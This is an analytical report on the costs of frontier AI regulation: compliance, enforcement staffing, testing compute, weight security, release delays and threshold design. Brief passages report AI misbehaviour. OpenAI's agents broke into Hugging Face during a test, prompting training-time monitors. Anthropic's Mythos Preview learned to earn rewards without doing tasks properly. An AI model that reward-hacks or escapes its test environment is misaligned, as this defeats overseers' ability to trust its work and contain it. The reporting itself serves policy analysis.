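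The Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, called the requirements minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. The framework probably costs least for companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, because they need a similar document for the AI Office. The $2.7 million estimate is probably too high for them.

### What SB 53 costs California

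In August 2025 California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for SB 53, including attorneys, analysts and computer specialists. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations put the cost at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The department could not cover the work from its existing budget.

Legislators then moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, too late for the official estimate to include that office's costs. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) gives the amounts that the governor proposed for 2026-27:

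| Agency | Positions | 2026-27 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | 10 | $2.8 million | $2.7 million |

The Department of Justice still wanted eight people after it lost the job of receiving incident reports. It may have expected to spend more time on enforcement or just kept its earlier estimate. The late change raised the state's yearly cost by almost 30 percent.

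These amounts exclude court cases, which cost about $1,000 per courtroom hour, and any whistleblower complaints that the state's Labor Commissioner has to handle. They also exclude a one-off $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, because it has little to do with supervising developers.

California's ten posts are fewer than a tenth of the 106 in the staffing example for a full regulator. SB 53 costs little to administer largely because California has chosen to rely on what developers tell it. The state mostly receives reports, publishes summaries and sues companies that break the law. It does not repeat a developer's tests or keep a team watching each company.

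### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act drops that ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

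Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on new models, much as in California. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. They also have to register with the state's new AI office, which can write more detailed rules, so the cost of complying could rise without another vote in the legislature.

If the office cost $2.8 million a year, the same as California's ten posts, and seven developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year. That is a small amount for a company with $500 million in revenue, but if its other costs under the state's law came to $2.7 million, the $400,000 would increase them by about 15 percent.

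### Compliance hours estimated by language models

In 2025, Will Rinehart, a technology policy researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, estimated compliance costs by giving several language models the text of proposed AI laws and asking how many hours of work each law would require. For the RAISE Act, the models' estimates ranged from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

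A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the first year's work would take the equivalent of half to one and a half full-time employees. At $200 an hour, it would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. The SB 53 example above assumes about 9,000 hours, more than three times Rinehart's highest figure, mainly because it includes having two people available all year to handle incidents and complaints.

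His method is quick and treats every bill the same way, so it is useful for comparing them. It is less reliable for predicting what a company will spend. No developer had yet complied with the RAISE Act, so the models had no real accounts to learn from. Their estimates for later years differed by a factor of nearly six. Even if the estimates had matched, the models might all have been repeating the same assumptions from older government estimates of paperwork.

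A language model is also likely to count the tasks a law names and miss the work around them, such as meetings between lawyers and engineers about what a phrase means. Rinehart's figures also predate the 2026 amendments. Researchers could test the method by having models estimate the costs of an older law and comparing the estimates with the costs companies have since measured.

### Do more state laws multiply the cost?

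A developer that operates nationwide has to obey every state's law. If each one required separate work, complying in three states would cost three times as much as complying in one. But California and New York require much of the same work:

| Duty | California | New York | Extra work for the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Little, since one document can cover both |
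| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Little, since one document can cover both |
| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Another form and an earlier deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | None |
| Registration | No | Yes | A separate filing |
| Share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes | A separate payment |

For each of the first two duties, which involve most of the writing, one document can satisfy both states. An incident needs only one investigation, although the developer has to send the results to two offices. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already need people who can report some incidents within two days, so New York's deadline should not require a new team. Each of the remaining three duties applies in only one state, so there is no duplicate work.

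A developer can use the report from its yearly Illinois audit in other states that accept it, but might have to pay for another audit if a state sets different standards for auditors.

Suppose complying with SB 53 costs $2.7 million, and each further state takes half a year of a lawyer's time, at $200,000, to check the wording and file the forms. An audit costs $1 million.

| How similar the laws are | 3 states | 50 states |
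|---|---|---|
| Same documents accepted everywhere, no audit | $3.1 million | $12.5 million |
| Same documents and one audit accepted everywhere | $4.1 million | $13.5 million |
| Same documents, but a separate audit for each state | $6.1 million | $62.5 million |
| Separate documents, staff and audit for each state | $11.1 million | $185 million |

With three similar laws, duplication adds $400,000, or about 15 percent, to the cost of compliance. Complying with 50 similar laws would take only 2.5 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue. That would rise to 12.5 percent if every state wanted a separate audit, and to 37 percent if all the work had to be done separately for each state. The number of states therefore matters less than whether they accept each other's paperwork. The calculation leaves out the risk that courts in different states will interpret the same words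 differently, which would make legal advice more expensive.

State officials and companies have tried to limit duplication. Hochul presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to go further and treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have reduced paperwork, but California would have depended on other governments to notice and punish violations.

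### The case for a single federal law

Opponents of state regulation have used the cost of duplication to argue for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the provision warned that companies could face 50 different sets of rules, and pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

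President Trump took up the argument in an executive order that December. It says state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups. The order set up a group in the federal Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026, but Congress has not passed such a law.

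The count of 1,000 bills is a poor measure of what frontier developers pay, because most of those bills never became law and many dealt with other subjects, such as deepfakes or software for screening job applicants. Only three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Start-ups are also a poor example, because the main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

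The argument for pre-emption is stronger for future state requirements than for current ones. New York's AI office can write new rules, Illinois will require audits, and other states may copy SB 1047 instead of SB 53. A federal law could keep these requirements from diverging. But a federal law that copied SB 53 would save a developer only about $400,000 a year compared with three similar state laws, and one that required testing and audits could cost a developer more than all three do now.

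## Which costs do the estimates leave out?

The estimates above mainly count the time of lawyers, policy staff and evaluators. They leave out the computing power used in tests, protection against theft of the model, staff taken off other work, and delayed releases. Computing for tests probably adds no more than a few million dollars per model. The strongest security could cost a developer billions, and in the example below a two-week delay costs about $250 million. Developers have published very little about what they spend on these items, and current laws impose few of these costs.

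### Computing power and experts for tests

Running a frontier model through a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, typically costs a few thousand dollars. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks about the Earth and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $2,502 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports similar prices for some models on a popular programming benchmark and warns that they burden small academic groups. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents, left out one model's run on a web-browsing benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000.

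One leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That paid for only one run of each model on each benchmark, which can mislead because agents are inconsistent. On one benchmark, an agent's score fell from 60 percent to 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Researchers can make simple question-and-answer benchmarks a hundred times smaller and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can make agent benchmarks only two to three and a half times smaller.

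Developers' attacks on their own safeguards use far more computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) to look for weaknesses in its system, and planned two more weeks of tests by people. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* prices a common Nvidia chip at $2.50 an hour, and at that rate the computing would cost $1.75 million.

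| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| One model on *EarthVerse* | Up to $3,272 |
| One agent on PaperBench, which asks it to reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |
| The same, eight times each | About $320,000 |
| OpenAI's attacks on its own system before GPT-5.6 | About $1.75 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour |

If a law had forced OpenAI to do all this extra work, it would have added about a third to the €4.4 million estimated above for a large developer under the EU rules. That is still a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

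Paying people may become the more expensive part of testing. To measure how long a task an AI agent can complete, METR pays skilled people to do the same tasks and times them. David Rein, who works on this at METR, estimated in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that timing people on the main set of tasks had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Creating the tasks cost more. He expects timing people to become expensive once the tasks take them weeks or months.

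Suppose an evaluator needs 100 tasks that each take a person a month, and pays three people $100 an hour each to attempt every task. At 160 hours a month, the attempts cost $4.8 million. The evaluator can reuse the results for many models, but only until the tasks become too easy for new models.

### Monitoring models during training

Since its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI has also spent much more on monitoring its models during training and testing. Detectors inside its most capable models now flag suspicious activity to larger automated systems and, if necessary, to staff. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so somebody must always be available.

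OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute that the company monitors, meaning the computing used to run models rather than train them. At that rate, a developer that monitored $500 million of inference a year would spend about $100 million on monitoring, roughly 20 times the €4.4 million EU estimate.

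No law specifically requires this kind of monitoring. But the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office might eventually expect something like it from every frontier developer. In that case, the computing for this monitoring would cost far more than the documents and tests in the existing estimates.

### Protecting model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it and remove its safeguards. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and SL5 the most capable governments, even when the theft is one of their top priorities.

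Developers do not publish their security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, developers have yet to pay for the most expensive measures.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what the top level would involve. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A developer would have to:

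- keep its research network physically separate from the internet;
- build shielded facilities to standards that the US government uses for secret information;
- vet and monitor staff closely, and require two people to approve critical operations;
- inspect hardware for tampering, and screen all outside data before using it.

Some of these measures would also slow research. Computers that hold the weights would have to stay in one building, and large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it impossible for developers to train one model across several distant data centres. The standard focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips with new security features.

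There seems to be no public estimate of what one developer would pay to move up a security level. The closest figure is for a national programme. The American think tank IFP estimates, in an essay for its collection *The Launch Sequence*, that building full-scale SL5 data centres would require "tens of billions in funding". Under its proposal, the government would own the data centres and run them with private companies.

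That figure overstates the extra cost of security, because it seems to include the data centres, which someone would build anyway. Suppose an SL5 data centre costs $20 billion and a tenth of that pays for the extra protection. The security then costs $2 billion, or $400 million a year over five years. That annual cost is nearly 80 times the EU estimate, but the one-tenth share is a guess.

A data centre security rule introduced in 2030 could cost more than the same rule introduced today, because developers would have more finished buildings to alter. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, argues that building in protection from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. It warns that data centres now under construction will not withstand advanced attacks by governments.

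The cost also depends on who sets the standard. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemical factories, and compared four ways of securing AI developers. They conclude that mandatory government standards would give the strongest protection and probably cost the industry the most. A certification scheme run by developers would cost less, but its standards might be weaker so that companies would join.

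*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 depends on help that only governments can provide, such as intelligence officers who detect foreign infiltrators. The public would pay for that help, and none of the oversight budgets described earlier includes it. No frontier AI law in force requires SL5. SB 1047 came closer, since it would have required developers to protect covered models against sophisticated hackers.

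### Staff taken off other work

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also left model training for safety and security work. Each team had to meet strict goals before its members could return to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

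No law required Anthropic to do this. It acted because its new Mythos model had become an attractive target for hackers and its staff were using so many AI agents that existing controls could not keep up.

Anthropic has not published the cost. If the 150 engineers each cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on the project, their time was worth about $19 million. That is more than three times the $5.8 million estimated above for a full year under SB 1047. The engineers were already on the payroll, so Anthropic's salary bill may not have risen. The company mainly lost the features they would otherwise have built, and nobody outside it can say what those were worth.

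Anthropic disrupted its model training as well. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it imposed a freeze of about a month on changes to the simulated tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Its staff found problems in more than 10 percent of those tasks. The company had good commercial reasons to fix these problems, since a model that learns to cheat is also a worse product.

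### How much does a delay cost?

In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure. It also held back a larger training run until 28 August and delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next major model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount.

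OpenAI also chose to pause training. Its safety policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached the highest level of cyber risk, and it had found that Astra might reach that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety.

A pause can leave expensive chips idle. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost the owner more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. At the same rate, a two-week delay would cost about $19 million. But a developer that pauses one training run can use the chips for something else, and OpenAI continued with smaller runs and tests. Lost sales could cost a developer much more than idle chips.

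The following example is illustrative. A developer earns $65 billion a year, and its next model would raise that by 10 percent, or $6.5 billion. If the model comes out two weeks late, the developer loses:

$6.5 billion × 2 ÷ 52 = $250 million

The Future Society estimated that complying with the draft EU rules would cost €1.41 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The delay costs about 150 times as much, and about 50 times the newer estimate of €4.4 million. The developer would lose €4.4 million in about seven hours of delay.

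This calculation assumes that sales missed during the two-week delay are never recovered. Suppose instead that the model would have sold for six months before a successor replaced it, and that the successor also comes two weeks late. The model still brings in its full $3.25 billion, but two weeks later. If the developer could have earned 10 percent a year on that money, the delay costs it only $12.5 million.

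The result also depends on whether the rule delays the developer's rivals. Suppose $150 million of the $250 million would have come from customers leaving other developers, and $100 million from new spending on AI. If a rule delays every developer by two weeks, this one keeps its lead and still wins those customers later, so it loses only the $100 million. If the rule delays this developer alone, a rival may launch first. Losing 1 percent of its existing revenue to that rival for a year would cost another $650 million.

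| What happens during a two-week delay | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| The developer never recovers the extra sales | $250 million |
| The developer makes the same sales two weeks later | $12.5 million (lost interest) |
| The rule delays all rivals equally | $100 million |
| A rival launches first and takes 1 percent of existing revenue for a year | $900 million |

A delay reduces the developer's profit by less than its revenue, because the developer would have had to pay for computing to serve the extra customers. If computing used up half the revenue, losing $250 million in revenue would mean losing $125 million in profit. Even the full $250 million is only 0.4 percent of the developer's annual revenue. Four such delays a year would cost $1 billion, or 1.5 percent, which a company this size could survive.

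None of these figures includes what customers lose while waiting for a model's release. Safeguards can also cause smaller losses after release. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence.

### Do the rules cause delays?

The laws in force in Europe and California do not require a developer to wait for a regulator's permission to release a model. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety report before release, but a developer can write most of the report while finishing the model. The report adds a delay cost only if it is late, and a one-day delay costs about $18 million in the example above.

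The American government has delayed releases in other ways. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. According to DW, the public launch followed weeks later, after officials had reviewed the security risks. OpenAI could still sell to its partners and continue testing in the meantime, so it probably lost less than if the whole release had been delayed.

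That month the government also ordered Anthropic, under export control law, to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough. A company that does this loses existing sales, and its customers lose tools they rely on. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

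The compliance estimates for the EU and state laws rightly exclude both events, because those laws didn't cause them. But a frontier developer calculating what regulation costs it would count both. A law that let officials hold back a model, such as the later stages of Belfield's proposal, would make delays like these a regular risk. Its cost would depend far more on how quickly officials decided than on how many documents they asked for.

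### Would developers have done it anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to spend the money and time described above, so a law requiring the same work would have added almost no cost for them. Requiring much of the basic security work might also add little cost. RAND noted in July 2026 that the measures at lower security levels closely match good industry practice, which most frontier developers may already follow.

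It is hard to attribute costs or benefits to a rule because both depend on what the developer would have spent without it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on testing, monitoring and security, and a new law requires all of it. If the developer would have spent $95 million anyway, the law costs it $5 million and adds only $5 million of safety work. If competition would have pushed the developer to cut its spending to $40 million, the law costs it $60 million and preserves $60 million of safety work.

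If a rule is cheap because companies already do the work it requires, its defenders cannot also count that work as a benefit of the rule. The rule may still force one careless developer to catch up, even if it changes nothing at the others. It may also require developers to publish information they would have kept to themselves, which costs them little and may be useful to everyone else.

Supporters of regulation add that voluntary work may not last. IFP argues that a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals do not. The developer also bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies may see security as an expensive constraint that slows them down.

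Anthropic's safety policy is evidence for this view. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies partly on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals for security, safeguards and other work. Missing a goal may embarrass the company but does not require it to pause development.

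Later events in 2026 are evidence on the other side. Anthropic moved its engineers only two months after it weakened the pledge, and in the summer it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI kept its promise to pause even though its rivals had made no matching commitment. But these interruptions were short, and the summer pauses followed incidents that had already damaged both companies' reputations, so they do not show that either company would stop for six months while a rival overtook it.

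A rule that applied to every developer would make stopping less costly for each of them. In the delay example, the loss falls from $250 million to $100 million when all rivals must also wait, and no developer risks losing existing customers to a competitor that launches first. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace.

Existing laws would not have prevented Anthropic's change of policy. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum standard that companies cannot change. For a developer that wanted to launch before it met that standard, the incremental cost would include the whole delay.

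## Will the number of regulated developers stay small?

The number of companies at the frontier will probably stay small, but the number of models above a fixed compute threshold is growing fast. By mid-2025, 12 developers had trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The main duties in the state laws probably apply to between five and ten developers. A regulator could afford to supervise either group. The smaller companies in the EU's group would find compliance much harder to afford. A higher threshold would exempt them but also leave some capable models unregulated.

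### More models every year

The Future Society found two or three models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP in late 2023. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified 33 and could not rule out another 22. Its researchers calculated training compute from published details of hardware, model size and data where they could, and otherwise inferred it from test scores. When they checked the test-score method on models whose compute they knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so some models near the threshold may be misclassified.

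There seems to be no reliable newer count. Developers announced roughly two models above the threshold each month in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that rate, the total would reach about 70 by the end of 2026. The true number may be higher. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

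A fixed threshold covers more models over time because the largest training runs keep growing. The first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Two years after Grok-3, it would therefore use:

4.6 × 10^26 × 4.6 × 4.6 ≈ 10^28 FLOP

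A model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then have used 1 percent as much compute as the largest, and a model at the EU's threshold would have used 0.1 percent. Companies far behind the leaders can afford training runs of that size.

Epoch AI projected the number of notable models under three scenarios. In the median scenario, past trends continue and the largest training run uses a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion, and in the aggressive one it reaches about $1 trillion.

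| Scenario | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Released in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | 56 |

For the EU's lower threshold, researchers forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

### Far fewer developers than models

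OpenAI had eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, Google six and Anthropic five. Nine other developers had the remaining 14: Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection, Nvidia, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu.

A regulator's workload depends on both the number of developers and the number of releases. In the staffing example above, officials spend six staff-months on each release, and every developer needs a standing team of five. Ten extra releases a year from existing developers take as many staff as one new developer that releases nothing. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 68 new models a year would pass 10^26 FLOP between 2027 and 2030, and reviewing them would take 34 people, 20 more than in the example. A government could easily afford the extra staff if it could find the specialists.

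The counts are only a rough guide to this work. They include old models, such as the original GPT-4, that need little attention once their developers have replaced them. But they count a model and any later versions built on it as one, and a new version can have new abilities that officials would want to examine.

The number of developers near the frontier should grow much more slowly than the number of models above a fixed threshold. In the median scenario, 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest training run's compute, so they come from at most 11 developers. In the conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level. Belfield's estimate of five to ten companies could therefore still be about right in 2030. It would probably be too low in the aggressive scenario, where 56 models exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute.

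### How many companies do the rules reach?

In late 2024 the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models put the number of companies developing models with systemic risk at "a handful". The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of these models, but none seems to be public.

The Code of Practice had 26 early signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28, plus xAI for the safety chapter. By September the list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had shrunk to 21 plus xAI, as eight little-known companies had dropped off and one had joined. The reason is unclear, but some of the eight may not have made their own general-purpose models.

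The number of companies that have signed the Code is a poor measure of how many frontier developers there are. Only four of the 21 full signatories (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) are on Epoch AI's list of 12 developers. Seven of the 12, including Meta, Nvidia and all three Chinese companies, have not signed any part of the Code.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information, in late August 2026, to a larger number of companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* confirms the widely reported figure of more than 30, but that figure covers only the requests about copyright and training data. Those companies had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor held informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission separately questioned developers of some of the most advanced models about safety. The Commission's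 Henna Virkkunen would not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The duties on copyright and training data apply to every general-purpose model, so the figure of 30 is a poor guide to the number of frontier developers. If none of the Code's signatories was among the 30, those duties reach more than 50 companies. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, suggests a similar scale. AIAL found training-data summaries for 39 models and thought 20 more should have had one.

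The state laws cover fewer companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI almost certainly exceed both the $500 million revenue threshold and the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and the largest Chinese technology companies have enough revenue, but it is less clear which of them have trained a large enough model and offer it in those states. This suggests that the laws cover five to ten developers. New York's registration requirement should eventually produce an official count.

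### What €1 million means to two companies

Suppose a rule costs every developer €1 million a year, whether it is a leading laboratory or a small company that publishes its model's weights and earns money by helping businesses use the model. The Commission estimated in late 2024 that a 10^25 FLOP training run cost tens of millions of euros, so a model that cost €20 million to train could be large enough to pose a systemic risk under the Act.

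| | Leading laboratory | Small open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €50 billion | €10 million |
| Cost of its latest model | €2 billion | €20 million |
| €1 million as a share of revenue | 0.002% | 10% |
| €1 million as a share of the model's cost | 0.05% | 5% |
| Time needed to earn €1 million | About 10 minutes | About 5 weeks |

The leading laboratory could pay without changing its plans, but the small developer might have to give up five engineers at €200,000 each. Under the earlier EU estimate of about €3.6 million for a developer just above the threshold, the small developer would spend more than a third of its revenue on compliance.

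The European Commission warns that publishing a model's weights may also make some duties harder to meet, because users can remove the safeguards. A laboratory that keeps its model on its own servers can add a filter when it finds a problem, but an open-weight developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. It may therefore need to test more before release, when it has not yet earned anything from the model.

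### Do fixed costs protect the largest companies?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects established companies from competition. A large company can spread a fixed cost over many customers, while a small one has to charge each customer more or accept a lower profit. If both companies in the example earned €200 a year from each customer, the rule would cost the leading laboratory less than half a cent per customer and the small developer €20. The small developer might lose customers or investors, or decide not to train a large model, so a large company could gain from a rule that raised its own costs.

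Supporters of regulation reply that thresholds exempt new companies, which is largely true of the state laws. The small developer, with revenue of €10 million, would not have to write a safety framework in California. A company that had just passed $500 million in revenue could easily afford one, since the earlier estimate of $2.7 million for complying with SB 53 would be about 0.5 percent of its revenue.

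The reply is weaker for the EU, where the systemic-risk threshold depends on compute, not revenue. Even if the Code's simpler procedures for small companies halved the €1 million bill, the small developer would still pay 5 percent of its revenue. It might stop training just below 10^25 FLOP to avoid the cost, but it would then have to compete with the large laboratories using a weaker model.

Compliance probably does little to keep competitors out of the frontier. A new company that wants to match the leaders needs at least $1 billion for a training run, so another $5 million for compliance will rarely decide whether it tries. The rules disadvantage companies that can afford a 10^25 FLOP model but not a leading one, including European and open-weight developers. There is little direct evidence yet of how much the rules have harmed them, because enforcement began only in August 2026.

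A revenue threshold also exempts some companies that are small only in revenue. A start-up could raise several billion dollars and train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything, and California's main duties would not apply to it. The research-spending test in Anthropic's proposal would close this gap.

### What happens when the threshold rises

According to Bertuzzi, the EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023, and experts and European governments have urged the Commission to update it. The Commission can do so without a new law, but had not committed to a change by April 2026. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use fixed thresholds will have to either raise them or cope with a large number of models.

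Applying higher thresholds to Epoch AI's mid-2025 list shows which developers would have dropped out:

| Threshold | Developers still covered |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | All 12 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu |
| 10^26 FLOP | xAI and probably Anthropic, with Google and OpenAI uncertain |

The first increase would have halved the number of developers. At seven staff per developer, as in the staffing example, the regulator would have needed 42 fewer people, saving about $15 million a year. Mistral and Nvidia would have avoided the cost of the systemic-risk duties, as would ByteDance and Huawei if they offered their models in the EU. The second increase would have removed Meta and Zhipu, which both publish the weights of some of their models.

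Compute is an imperfect guide to which of these companies matter. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues named models from eight developers as examples of the frontier. Three of the eight, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, had no model among the 33 that Epoch AI identified, although some of theirs may have been among the 22 uncertain ones. The present threshold may therefore already exclude capable models from China, and a higher one would exclude more.

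This gap is likely to widen because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the threshold rises every year to keep the number of developers at six, it will eventually exempt models more capable than any the EU regulated in 2025. An exempted model that could help someone build a biological weapon would still be dangerous, even if a rival had released a better one.

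Society may, however, adapt to a given level of capability. For example, a model becomes less useful to hackers once software companies have fixed the weaknesses it can find. The European Commission lists such adaptation as one reason the set of models with systemic risk may change. How quickly the threshold should rise therefore depends on how well defences keep up, which cannot be measured by counting models.

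The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as how many people use it and what tools it can operate. The think tank Third Way notes that officials decide this case by case. They first have to notice the model and gather evidence about it, so some of the staff saved by raising the threshold would have to watch the companies below it. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, which adds to the staff's work.

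Another option is to add a higher threshold and keep the present one. Each developer above the higher threshold would have a standing team of five supervisors, while each developer between the two thresholds would have one supervisor and the usual reviews of its releases. With six developers in the lower group, this would take 18 more people than exempting them and cost about $6 million more a year. But the six would still have to pay for their own compliance unless the law also gave them fewer duties.

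## What can a regulator learn only from the companies it regulates?

A frontier developer knows things about its training runs, unreleased models and accidents that a regulator cannot find out without its help. Officials who cannot check a company's claims cannot tell whether it is obeying the law, so a small public body is worse value than its budget suggests. In the example below, a company that could save $250 million by skipping a duty would have a financial reason to comply only if it expected at least a 42 percent chance of paying the maximum EU fine. Governments also depend on developers for access, staff and free use of their models, though there is little evidence so far that this has changed a regulator's decisions.

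### What only the developer sees

Once a developer releases a model, anyone can pay to use and test it. Outsiders know much less about what happens inside the company.

| Subject | What the developer knows | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | When each run starts, how much compute it uses and what goes wrong | Rough estimates from purchases of chips and energy |
| Internal tests | Every result, including those of failed and abandoned tests | The results that the developer publishes |
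| Unreleased models | What they can do | Almost nothing, unless the developer grants access |
| Incidents | Records of what its models did | Traces on other people's computers, if anyone notices them |
| Internal use | Which work its staff hand over to models | The developer's own figures |

The AI Office can demand some of this information by law, but its staff first have to know what to ask for.

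Internal use matters because a model that does AI research could speed up the development of the next one. Outsiders can test whether a released model can do a research task, but only the company can count how often its staff rely on one. Many of the published measures come from the laboratories themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern".

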